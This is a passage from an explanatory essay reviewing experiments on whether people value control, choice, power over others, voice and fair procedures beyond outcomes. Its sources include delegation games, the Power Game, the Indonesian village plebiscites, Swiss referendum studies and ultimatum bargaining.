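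Hurry explains little of this. After Grüner and Rohde removed the fastest respondents, the figures were still 23% and 36%. Carelessness may explain more, because someone clicking at random would take the first gamble a third of the time in the one-step version and half the time in the two-step version. Some participants also saw a fourth gamble that paid at least as much as two of the others whichever way the coin fell. When all four appeared together, 39% still picked one of those two, which suggests some were careless. But random clicking would explain the whole gap of 14 percentage points only if about 84% of the sample did it.

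The 41% is not directly comparable with Freundt and colleagues' 53.8%. Grüner and Rohde asked each person for a single gamble and used a statistical model to infer how the value of choice varies across the population, so their figure depends more on the model's assumptions. Freundt and colleagues observed each person at ten prices. But their participants had signed up to a website for paid studies and may represent the public less well than the German panel does.

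The larger difference is that nobody else chose for participants in the German study. Those who took the single gamble had looked at all three and selected it, and they avoided only another question. Grüner and Rohde regard their experiment as a test of people's taste for independence, because the researchers had decided which gamble would stand alone. That seems a stretch, since participants could still take any of the three. The negative average is better evidence that people dislike additional decisions than that they dislike being in charge.

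On that reading, the two studies are consistent, because many people may find choosing a slight nuisance but object more to a stranger choosing for them. Participants in the online experiment who kept control had an extra decision to make, so the amount they were willing to pay is already net of that nuisance. The coin version, where nobody else decides, is closer to the German design, and the average value of choosing in the coin version was much nearer to zero.

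Surprisingly, German participants who scored high on openness, the personality trait associated with curiosity, were more likely to give up the choice and take the single gamble. So were people on the political right, compared with those on the centre-left, even though right-wing parties tend to talk more about personal freedom and responsibility.

In a 2020 experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, as Grüner and Rohde describe it, participants stated what they would pay for sets of news and media websites. On average they valued a set less than the best site in it, and only 25 to 30% placed a positive value on having the extra options. In the hospital survey that Le Lec and Tarroux later worked on with Ferreira, however, most respondents favoured the larger set at least once. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the website participants feared picking badly from a longer list, a worry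 that matters less to someone comparing plans for Mr Green and Mr Yellow.

### Why people avoid choosing

Some people seem to like leaving things to chance. In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017), 29% of participants were willing to pay for a random device to choose between gambles for them, and in a later experiment 40% were. Freundt and colleagues note that the first figure is close to their own 27.1%. A participant with this taste might treat the stranger's choice as random. Such people should also waver between nearly equal gambles, which would make their choices less consistent, and 34% of the moderately consistent participants would pay not to choose, compared with 22% of the most consistent. People may pay for randomness because they can't convincingly toss a coin in their heads.

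People paid twice as much to avoid a stranger's choice as to avoid a coin flip, which a liking for randomness alone can't explain. Freundt and colleagues could not tell how many of the 27.1% wanted chance to decide and how many just wanted to avoid deciding.

Avoiding blame is another reason to delegate a choice. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate that choice to someone else. The people who lost out could then pay to punish the others. When a delegate had picked the unfair division, they directed most of their punishment at the delegate, and participants delegated more often when punishment was possible. The benefit of delegating here is instrumental, because it protects people from punishment for a decision that affects others. In Freundt and colleagues' task, a bad pick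 hurt only the participant, who could blame only herself, though some people may have delegated to avoid even that.

People also seem to get less satisfaction from choosing when the options are bad. Grüner and Rohde cite hypothetical-choice experiments in which people were more satisfied with an outcome they had chosen than with one chosen for them, except when they disliked all the options. Even then, many preferred to choose.

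The best-known evidence against choice is about having too many options. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 3% of shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams bought a jar, compared with 30% of those who stopped at a display of six. Psychologists call this choice overload. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, they found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Too many options may discourage people in particular circumstances, such as when they have no clear preference beforehand, but not in general. Choice overload also can't explain why more than a quarter of people would pay a stranger to pick between two gambles they had been comparing for several minutes.

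## Which kind of control do people want: independence, influence or power over others?

People who pay to keep a decision may want to stop others from deciding for them, to choose for themselves, or to decide what other people get. Their motive affects whether they would accept being rich but powerless. A person who only wants to be left alone could be content without any political control, provided her rulers did leave her alone. No income, however high, could satisfy someone who wants influence, meaning a real share in the decisions that bind everyone. As Russell noticed, not everyone can have power over others.

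Bartling, Fehr and Herz's delegation experiment can't separate these motives, because a principal who kept the right to decide avoided depending on the agent, carried out her own plan and determined the agent's earnings at the same time.

### Freedom, power and interference

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, distinguish the possible motives by whose preferences determine whose outcome. A person has freedom if her preferences determine what she gets, and power if they determine what someone else gets. She experiences interference if someone else's preferences determine what she gets.

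They measure all three with the same formula. In its simplest version, freedom is

Σ p(o, t) · log₂ [ p(o | t) / p(o) ],

where t is what she prefers, o is what she gets, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer card A or card B. If she picks the card herself, she is certain to get A when she prefers A, although the overall chance of A is only a half. The logarithm of 1 divided by ½ is 1, and the same goes for B, so her freedom is 1. If a stranger picks without knowing what she likes, her chance of getting A is a half whatever she prefers, and her freedom is 0.

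For interference, t stands for the stranger's preferences instead of hers. Interference is 1 if the stranger picks the card that suits him and 0 if a coin toss decides. With a coin toss, she therefore has no freedom but suffers no interference.

In 2013, Neri and Rommeswinkel had 244 students in Cologne play a card game in pairs. Each player earns more from one of two cards. Player 1, for example, might earn 75 points from one and 25 from the other. She first bids for the right to pick the card, and the computer then draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she pays the price and picks. Otherwise Player 2 picks and neither player pays. Each player learns which card pays them more only after the bidding, and never learns which card pays the other player more. Player 2's pick is therefore the better card for Player 1 about half the time.

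A Player 1 who cares only about her average earnings should bid 25 points, the difference between a guaranteed 75 and an average of 50. If she dislikes risk, she should bid more. Neri and Rommeswinkel therefore also asked participants to choose between guaranteed amounts and gambles with the same payoffs, and used their choices to predict how much each person would bid if she cared only about money. Actual bids exceeded these predictions by about 20% of the stake on average, or roughly 10 points when the stake was 50.

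To find out why, Neri and Rommeswinkel changed what the winning bidder gained. In half of the rounds of the standard game, Player 2 earned the same whichever card Player 1 picked, so winning gave her no power over him. Bids in these rounds were hardly different from bids in the others. In another version, winning still stopped Player 2 from deciding, but it left Player 1 with only one card, which always paid her the higher amount. People who enjoy choosing should have bid less in this version, but in most rounds participants bid more than in the standard game. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most participants were averse to interference and cared little for freedom or power. They estimate that interference aversion best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the version.

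Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The 56% comes from versions in which the winner both avoided interference and got to choose, so a liking for choosing would explain the bids equally well. The 77% comes from only 22 people in the single-card version, where neither freedom nor power was a possible alternative explanation.

The argument therefore depends on comparing the versions, which Neri and Rommeswinkel did among the 64 people whose bids already fitted interference aversion best. With 50 points at stake, these people overbid by about 19 points whether or not winning gave them a choice of cards. But the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points either way, so a taste for choosing could account for almost half of the overbidding without being detected.

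They also did not run a version in which a computer picked the card instead of Player 2. They inferred interference aversion from the gap between people's bids and their choices among gambles, and they acknowledge that other differences between the two tasks could contribute to that gap. For example, someone who bids too much because she likes winning would look averse to interference.

### Replacing the other person with a program

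In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), who also worked on the hospital survey, repeated the delegation experiment with students in France and Japan and analysed the choices of 274 principals. Some principals faced a human agent, as in the original. Others faced a computer program, with no other person involved. The program always chose the alternative that paid the agent more and set its effort at random. The rest faced the same program acting for a human, who received the agent's earnings but made no decisions that counted.

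A principal who faces only a program has nobody to be independent of and nobody to have power over. If she still values the decision right, Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to self-reliance, the desire to carry out her own decision. When the program acts for a human, keeping control also gives her power over that person's earnings. Only with a human agent can she also be avoiding another person's interference. The strength of each motive can therefore be found by subtraction:

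- power = value of control when a program acts for a human − value when there is only a program
- independence = value of control with a human agent − value when a program acts for a human

The average values, in points, were as follows. In France 100 points were worth €2.50, and in Japan 300 yen.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A human agent | 41.3 | 19.3 |
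| A program acting for a human | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |

French principals valued control nearly as much when they faced only a program as when they faced a person, and none of the differences was significant. Japanese principals valued control most when no other person was involved. There is only weak evidence that they disliked independence and power (p < 0.1 for each). Self-reliance was the only motive with a significant positive value in either country. Ferreira and colleagues ran extra sessions to test whether principals just wanted to avoid leaving their earnings to chance, and found no significant evidence of this.

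This quantity may not be purely "self-reliance", because it captures everything that led principals to value the delegation gamble above the control gamble, including any confusion or preference reversals. It is less plausible that principals mistook their minimum requirement for an opening bid in a negotiation, since they had little reason to haggle with a program that set its effort at random.

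Such errors are less likely to distort the estimates of independence and power, because a mistake that is equally common in every group cancels out in the subtraction. But each group had only 41 to 58 principals per country, so Ferreira and colleagues could have missed modest effects.

### How far the two results conflict

Both teams found little sign that people valued power over the other player, but they disagree about whether people mind more when the alternative decision-maker is a person. Ferreira and colleagues have the more direct evidence, since they varied this and Neri and Rommeswinkel did not. However, the average value of choosing fell by half in the coin version of Freundt and colleagues' experiment, which points towards interference aversion. Interference aversion probably explains some of the value people place on control, but is unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

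The disagreement about choosing is partly about definitions. Neri and Rommeswinkel define freedom as being able to pick between alternatives, while self-reliance means seeing one's own decision carried out. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the wish to carry out a decision may crowd out the wish for independence, and that freedom of choice does not. The designs fit that suggestion. A principal writes down which alternative and how much effort she would choose, so delegating means dropping her own plan. A bidder in the card game has no such plan because she doesn't yet know which card she will want.

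On either account, participants were mainly protecting their own affairs. Someone who dislikes interference would object to rulers who decided how she lived, even if they decided well, but she might be satisfied if they kept out of her life. Someone who values self-reliance wants to make her own plans and carry them out. Neither motive gives much reason to want a vote for its own sake, because one vote would do little to satisfy either. But neither team offered participants a share in a joint decision, so their results don't rule out that people want one.

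### Sharing a decision with someone else

The pairs in the Cologne replication had something closer to political control. The two members had to agree on every decision, so each had a veto. Buffat and colleagues found a much smaller premium in pairs where both members were satisfied with how they had decided than in the other pairs. In four of the ten games, the satisfied pairs' premium was not significantly different from zero.

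Other evidence from the sessions suggests that the two groups of pairs worked together differently. Members of the satisfied pairs made the same first proposal for the agent's minimum effort 89% of the time, compared with 72% in the dissatisfied pairs. They were also less likely to confirm a proposal before discussing it with their partner (about 10% of the time, compared with 33%).

If the difference isn't just due to confusion, people may be more willing to give up authority when their partner listens to them. But Buffat and colleagues measured what a pair would give up to keep a decision from the agent, not what a member would give up to keep her veto over her partner, which is the closer parallel to a share in government. A member might insist on her say within the pair and still be happy for the pair to delegate the decision to the agent.

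### Deciding what other people get

Participants in the card game may have shown no taste for power because Player 1 never learned which card suited Player 2, so she could affect his earnings only without knowing how. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) let participants set another person's earnings exactly.

They ran their "Power Game" with 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University. Two players each receive $12.30 by default, but one can pay to choose what the other gets, from $0 to $16.30. The price varies by round, up to $2, and paying never earns that player anything.

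Some people might pay because they care how much the other player gets. To identify them, Pikulina and Tergiman later offered participants the same outcomes as fixed packages. Suppose a participant paid $1 and gave the other player $16.30. She would later choose between a package of $11.30 for herself and $16.30 for him, and one of $12.30 each. She should choose the first package if she had paid because she cared how much he earned, and the second if she had paid for the pleasure of setting his earnings.

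Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 participants whose choices followed a consistent pattern. Of these, 27.5% paid to set the other player's earnings but would not pay for the same outcome when it was offered as a package. Another 4.5% paid for the package but paid more when they could set the amount themselves, so about 32% liked power in some form. The paper's total of 36% also includes the roughly 4% who disliked power. Another 47.8% never paid for either option.

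The paper opens with Russell's claim that people who are moderately comfortable will pursue power rather than wealth. In this game, nearly half of the participants would not give up even 25 cents for power, but a secure $12.30 does not make someone comfortable in Russell's sense.

The 27.5% who wanted power alone would pay $1.08 on average, about 9% of their earnings. They gave the other player an average of $9.91, which was $2.39 less than he would have received if they had left him alone. But they don't seem to have been pursuing any particular result. When they played the game again, most were still willing to pay for power, but only about a third of those gave the same amounts as before.

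Pikulina and Tergiman then changed the game to see what these people were paying for. Only 4% (two people) still showed a taste for power when the money went to a charity instead of a person, and 2% (one person) did when paying meant that a computer would pick the other player's earnings at random. Each version had only about 50 consistent participants, but the drop is still large, and it suggests that people who like power want to determine directly what happens to another person. This also helps explain why earlier experiments, in which participants could affect others only indirectly or blindly, found so little interest in power.

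In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) changed the game so that the more participants chose to spend, the more they could raise or lower the other player's earnings. They often bought a wider range of options than they used, and many spent just as much when they could change only the other player's "points", which were worth nothing. Gidseg concludes that people like having discretion over others, whatever they do with it. But some participants may have paid to change worthless points because they were bored. The charity version is evidence against boredom as the whole explanation, since it offered just as much to do.

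Participants used their power in different ways. Gidseg classed 28% as benevolent, because they never lowered the other player's earnings when they bought power, and 10% as malevolent, because they never raised them. The largest group, 37%, sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the other player's earnings. The remaining 24% bought power at most once. Personality and background did little to predict which group a participant fell into.

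### The taste for power in six countries

Students at two American universities may not be typical. Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people online in Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used Freundt and colleagues' two-step method, but applied it to payments to strangers instead of gambles.

A participant first makes a series of choices between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other an amount that varies. If she finds, for example, that a split of 3,000 and 1,500 is exactly as good as the equal split, she can then pay to choose between those two splits for two new strangers, or let another participant choose.

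Gomez-Martinez and Herz could find such a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% would pay nothing either way and 18.8% would pay to avoid deciding. On average, those who wanted to decide would give up 8.2% of their 2,000-point payment, and those who wanted to avoid it would give up 4.7%. The overall average was 2.5%, or about 4 pence. Among people whose choices in the first step were perfectly consistent, the average was slightly lower and 45% would pay nothing.

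When Freundt and colleagues applied the same method to people's own gambles, 53.8% would pay to choose. Power over others therefore seems to attract somewhat fewer people than personal control, although the samples differed. Some of the 41.4% may also have paid because they like choosing, no matter whom the choice affects, and the method can't separate that from a desire for power.

Aversion to power was much more common here than in the Power Game, where only about 4% of participants disliked having power. This may be because participants in the Power Game could give the other player the maximum and feel generous, whereas here they had to favour either equality or one of the strangers, which some people may find uncomfortable.

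People who would pay more for power tended to care less about equality. A participant who cared only about the strangers' total earnings would pay about 33 points more than one who accepted inequality only if the poorer stranger lost nothing, a sizeable difference given the average of 50 points.

Those willing to pay for power also viewed army rule and a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections more favourably, and democracy less favourably. They scored higher on social dominance orientation, a measure of how far people prefer some groups to dominate others. Their views on rule by experts did not differ from other people's. These links held when Gomez-Martinez and Herz controlled for age, income, education and personality, but they are weak. Willingness to pay for power accounts for less than 1% of the variation in each of these attitudes, so it would be a poor way to identify would-be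 autocrats. The data also can't show whether a taste for power shapes people's politics or the other way round.

### Does autonomy satisfy the desire for power?

People may seek powerful positions to avoid having anyone above them, even if they have no wish to rule others. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, using nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. People wanted power more if they experienced it as autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. Experiencing it as influence over others did not predict how much they wanted it. Gaining autonomy also reduced their desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

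This is compatible with the finding that 41.4% of people paid to divide money between strangers. They paid pennies, and many people could enjoy deciding for others without that being their main reason for wanting a senior job.

If the result carries over to politics, people who kept control of their own lives would care less about having no say in government, and more of them would accept being rich but powerless. The evidence is limited, though, because people give up nothing by saying they want power, and a high position in a hierarchy is not much like a vote. People without political control also keep their autonomy only as long as those in power allow it, so even someone who just wants to be left alone has a reason to want influence as protection.

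## How much do a fair procedure and a say matter when the outcome stays the same?

One vote or one speech at a public meeting rarely changes the result, so people who still value having a say must value something besides a better outcome. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s as part of procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how people make a decision rather than of what they decide.

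John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, published the founding experiments in 1975. They studied legal disputes and distinguished control over the decision from control over the process. A judge controls the decision, but the parties may control much of the process by choosing which evidence and arguments to present. Participants generally thought a trial was fairer when the parties had this control, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want to present their own case because it helps them get the result they deserve. If that were the only reason, nobody would care about speaking once the judge had decided.

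### Speaking after the decision

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether voice, a chance to state your view without the power to decide, makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome. They gave students a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. One group gave their opinions before the experimenter set the goal, another gave theirs afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and a third gave none. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those with no voice.

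Students who spoke before the goal was set could hope to influence it, so they may have rated the procedure highly because they thought speaking could get them a better goal. But students who spoke afterwards had no more influence than those who stayed silent, and they still thought the procedure was fairer. Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler have argued that people care about being heard because it shows that an authority respects them. However, the students didn't have to give up anything when they rated the procedure, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have given up to be heard.

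Having a say seems to help less when people suspect that nobody is listening. In two studies in *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), people appraised their own written assignments and were promised different amounts of influence over the evaluation. Those who felt their views were appreciated perceived more justice. The two laboratory studies in *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found that people's motivation to speak up depended on the authority who would hear their complaint.

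Having a say that doesn't change the outcome can even make people less satisfied. In the late 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who gave their opinion and then received a result that a peer also considered unfair could be more dissatisfied than people who never had a say. Psychologists call this the frustration effect.

### Unequal results from fair lotteries

People may consider a lottery fair even though it gives nobody a say. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) tested whether a fair lottery makes people more willing to accept unequal results. In one game, one player proposes an outcome and the other accepts or refuses it. They found that players accepted and refused proposals in much the same pattern whether the proposer could offer an equal split or a fair lottery, even though the lottery would leave one player with less than the other.

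In another game, where a random draw picked the offer, players accepted an unequal offer more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it favoured one side. Chance picked the offer either way, so players who refused were not just punishing a greedy opponent, a common explanation for refusing unfair offers. Sugden and Wang note more generally that people judge inequality less harshly when it comes from merit or an unbiased draw than from somebody's arbitrary choice.

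A biased lottery also changes what each player can expect to earn, so a dislike of biased lotteries may still be a concern about outcomes. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely procedural preferences*, tried to remove that possibility. They had pairs of people divide €6 under different procedures. In each one, a proposer picks either an equal split or a split that gives the other player, the responder, nine times as much as the proposer. The procedures differ in what the responder can do:

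- In the ultimatum game, she sees the proposal and can veto it, which leaves both players with nothing.
- In the yes-no game, she has the same veto but must decide whether to use it before she knows the proposal.
- In the dictator game, she can say whether she agrees, but the proposal goes through anyway.

Both proposals give the responder at least half, so she has little reason to use a veto. Participants who made the same choices under two procedures, and were sure that their partners would too, had no financial reason to prefer either, but they were still willing to pay for the one they liked better. This is good evidence that some people care about procedures themselves, though not only about their fairness. People whose moral judgements relied on equal rights were more likely to prefer one of the two games with a veto to a coin toss between them. Other choices were related to how simple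 or efficient participants thought a procedure was.

### A rule people voted for

People may also behave differently under a rule they helped to choose. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had 276 Brown University students play a game in groups of four, and each round paired them at random within their group. If both partners cooperated, they got 50 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. Defecting therefore earned more points whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only 7% of players cooperated.

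The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, which would cut the defector's payoff from 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player earns more by cooperating if her partner cooperates, but still earns more by defecting if her partner defects. She needs to be about 94% sure that her partner will cooperate before she can expect to earn more by cooperating.

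If groups that vote for the fine cooperate more than groups that have it imposed on them, the vote may not be the cause, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who like to cooperate (a selection effect). To remove this effect, Dal Bó and colleagues had a computer decide at random whether to count a group's votes. When the computer ignored the votes, it imposed the fine or left it out at random, and told the players it had done so. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group had made the decision.

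The shares who cooperated in the first round after the vote were as follows.

| What happened | Had voted for the fine | Had voted against it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group voted the fine in | 82% | 41% | 72% |
| Computer imposed the fine | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Group voted the fine down | 24% | 15% | 18% |
| Computer left the fine out | 24% | 4% | 15% |

Selection explains part of the difference between 72% and 50%. About three quarters of the players in groups that adopted the fine had voted for it, compared with about half of those in groups where the computer imposed it. But even among supporters of the fine, 82% cooperated when their group had chosen it, compared with 58% when the computer imposed it. After adjusting for selection, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when a group voted it in and by 36 when the computer imposed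 it.

Players can also infer from a successful vote that others in their group probably favour cooperation. The researchers therefore ran more sessions in which players learned whether at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine and its supporters knew it had received at least two votes, 62.5% of them cooperated, still well below 82%. This comparison is less reliable than the original because the extra sessions took place more than two years later with different students.

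The vote may have worked mainly by making players more confident in each other. A player who must be 94% sure that her partner will cooperate could be swayed by knowing that the group chose the fine, even if she places no value on voting. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, supports this reading. It confirmed the effect in the 2010 data but found none in an experiment where people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. In the first round, players who had opposed the fine were also no more likely to cooperate when their group had outvoted them than when the computer imposed it.

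### Village votes in Indonesia

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010), an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Each village could propose two building projects for funding by a national development programme: a general project, for which the whole village was responsible, and a women's project, for which women alone were responsible. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose their projects by plebiscite, a direct vote on the options, while the other 32 used the programme's normal meetings. Neighbourhoods drew up the list of options in the same way under both systems.

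An average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, voted in each plebiscite, whereas about 48 attended a typical meeting. Yet the two systems produced almost the same mix of general projects. In villages that voted, 59% of these projects were roads or bridges, 24% were irrigation, and 12% were water and sanitation. In villages that held meetings, the shares were 61%, 19% and 13%. The plebiscites did tend to move general projects to smaller and more central neighbourhoods, and women's projects to poorer ones.

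Villagers were much happier with the project when it was chosen by plebiscite rather than at a meeting. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme overall was 13 points higher. In the villages that voted, 84% planned to contribute labour to the project, compared with 70% in the others.

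Olken gives two reasons for thinking that the process mattered more than the projects. First, satisfaction rose among the people who had been able to vote. Both men and women were more satisfied with the general project, but men, who had no vote on the women's project, were hardly any more satisfied with that one. Second, satisfaction remained higher after Olken accounted for each project's type and location and whether it was the one the respondent had wanted. These adjustments reduced the rise in "matched my wishes" by about a quarter and the rise in expected benefit by about a third.

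Some of the answers still seem too favourable for procedure alone to explain. Villagers in the plebiscite group were 10 points more likely to say they would use the project, but voting for a road doesn't make it more useful. Perhaps the plebiscites led to better sites in ways Olken could not measure, or perhaps people who liked the vote gave more favourable answers to every question about the programme. Olken also surveyed people before any building began, so we don't know whether the satisfaction lasted.

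Even so, the experiment suggests that people may resent being left out of decisions that turn out well for them. The villages with meetings proposed much the same roads and bridges as those with plebiscites, but their residents were less content. They did not reject the result, since 70% of them still planned to work on the project. The plebiscites also gave people more than a voice, because the voters together made the decision, even though each had only a tiny share in it.

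### Are Swiss citizens happier because they can vote?

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer use the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from how decisions are made, over and above the results. Their best-known evidence, published in 2005, comes from Switzerland, where some cantons (regions) make it much easier than others to hold a referendum. Easier referendums might make people happier just by producing better policies. Frey and Stutzer therefore compared citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same policies but generally cannot vote. In simplified form, their estimate of procedural utility is

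(citizens' satisfaction where referendums are easy − citizens' satisfaction where they are hard) − (the same difference for foreigners).

They found that citizens gained more than foreigners from living where referendums were easy, and concluded that people value the right to take part.

The comparison works only if policies affect citizens and foreigners equally. Olken points out that the Swiss results are hard to interpret because cantons with more direct democracy also adopt different policies. Citizens may vote for policies that suit them better than they suit foreigners, and would then gain more even if they placed no value on voting. The link between referendums and happiness is also disputed. German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger direct democracy than French-speaking ones, so culture could explain differences in reported happiness. When David Dorn and colleagues re-examined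 the question with newer data in 2008, they found no robust link once they took culture into account. The Indonesian experiment is better evidence for procedural utility because Olken assigned the voting system at random.

### Accepting a decision after losing

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them "losers' consent." Lind and Tyler concluded in 1988 that fair procedures strongly affect what people think of authorities and institutions, but have less effect on what they think of a particular result. If so, people could be pleased with their income and still distrust those who provide it.

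Peter Esaiasson and colleagues argued in 2019 that researchers had overstated how much fair procedures increase people's acceptance of decisions. Across many experiments, they found that fair procedures helped, but that whether people liked the decision was by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted it. Good material results could therefore win a great deal of acceptance from a rich but powerless population without giving them any say, but a fair process might do little to reconcile them to decisions they strongly oppose.

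Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could make people more willing to accept a decision after losing the vote. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and the researchers made sure every decision went against them. Before seeing the results, about half used a display that showed other people's predicted positions and let them read and hear those people describe their experiences. About half had also told an AI interviewer about their own lives and views a week earlier.

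The display raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and had a similar effect on participants' understanding of how the group had reached them. It had a smaller and less certain effect on their stated willingness to abide by the decisions (0.34 standard deviations, p = 0.06), and it did not change their views on the policies. The interview made people feel more heard (0.51 standard deviations) but did not significantly increase their trust in the decisions or their willingness to abide by them.

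The display also raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing, which would resemble Folger's frustration effect. One of these participants later described judging the process by its result, saying that when a vote went the right way, "they must have listened". The comparison between people with and without interviews is weaker than the one for the display, because the interviewed participants had all chosen to come back for a second session, whereas the researchers newly recruited the others.

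### Can voice replace power?

The participants in the AI experiment had no power, because the researchers had fixed the results in advance. The researchers also selected which profiles to show so that the crowd appeared to favour the winning side. The display still increased trust. Whoever controlled such a system could therefore use it to win acceptance for decisions in which the public had no real part, and would give up far less than by sharing power.

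Chlaß and colleagues found that some participants gave up a veto when they expected it not to affect the payoffs and could still state an opinion without it. The veto was easy to give up because both possible proposals gave the responder at least half of the money. Citizens who gave up a veto over their government would also lose protection against its later decisions.

Giving people a say that changes little probably works best when they haven't yet learned how little it changes. Each student who gave an opinion on a fixed goal dealt with the experimenter once, and participants in the AI experiment saw only three decisions. People who lived for years under rulers who consulted them and never changed course would have many more chances to notice that their opinions had no effect. Folger's experiments suggest that they could then come to resent the consultation itself, although people who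 liked most of the decisions might never look closely enough to mind.

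## Why do people refuse unfair offers that would leave them richer?

People who have no say in a decision can sometimes refuse to go along with it, and some refuse even when it makes them poorer. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder can veto the split, leaving both with nothing.

Suppose the sum is £10 and both players care only about their own money. The responder should accept even a penny, because it is better than nothing. The proposer can work this out, so he should offer a penny and keep £9.99. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each player makes the best choice at every point in the game, given what will follow.

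### What people offer and what they refuse

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) tested this prediction with 21 pairs of players and sums of up to 10 German marks. According to Falk's summary of the results in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers. Experience had made proposers greedier, but their average offer was still far above the minimum.

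Later experiments produced similar figures. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. The 16% understates how willing people are to refuse low offers, because most responders received a fairly generous one. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) drew on several meta-analyses and found that the most common offer was half, while fewer than 4% of offers gave the responder a tenth or less. Nearly everyone refused the lowest offers, and refusals fell steadily as offers rose, until hardly anyone refused half. When researchers asked responders for the smallest share they would accept, the average answer was 27.1%.

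Offers vary widely between societies. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. More than three quarters of the Machiguenga offers were below 30%, yet responders refused only one. Proposers tended to offer more in societies where people traded more in markets and cooperated more with people outside their families.

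Henrich's team later studied more populations, including Kenyan farmers, whom CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares with American students. The farmers were much less willing than the students to accept low offers, and almost half of them refused offers of 30%. So the Machiguenga are not typical of poor rural people. But no society in this research has matched the prediction of near-zero offers (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*).

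Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half the money. Henrich and colleagues explained that accepting a large gift there creates a debt, which the giver can call in at any time, and makes the receiver subordinate. If they are right, some people turn down generous offers to avoid depending on the giver.

### Disliking inequality

The simplest explanation for most refusals is that people dislike getting less than somebody else. Ernst Fehr, who also worked on the authority game, and Klaus Schmidt turned this idea into a formula in 1999. If a person gets x and the other player gets y, her satisfaction is

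U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The number α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β is less than 1.

Take a responder with an α of 1 and a sum of £100. If the proposer offers her £30, he keeps £70, and accepting is worth 30 − (70 − 30) = −10 to her. Refusing is worth 0, because both players get nothing and are therefore equal. She refuses. An offer of £40 would be worth 40 − (60 − 40) = 20, so she would accept it. In general, someone offered a share s of less than half should accept only if

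s ≥ α / (1 + 2α),

which for her is one third, or £33.33. The average minimum of 27.1% corresponds to an α of about 0.6.

People seem to mind being behind much more than being ahead. In an experiment reported in *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, responders refused 44.0% of offers that gave them less than the proposer, but only 2.8% of offers that gave them at least as much. The formula doesn't explain why some Au and Gnau responders refused offers of more than half. Because β is less than 1, accepting such an offer is always worth more than 0, so nobody should refuse it.

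### Punishing bad intentions

The formula also leaves out why the offer is low. In 1995 Sally Blount asked students for the least they would accept out of $10, telling some that another player with a stake in the result would make the offer and others that a random device would set it. The average minimum was about $2.90 for the player and $1.20 for the random device. Players who care only about how much each person gets should have given the same answer in both cases. Bolton and colleagues similarly found that people accept unequal results more readily from a fair lottery.

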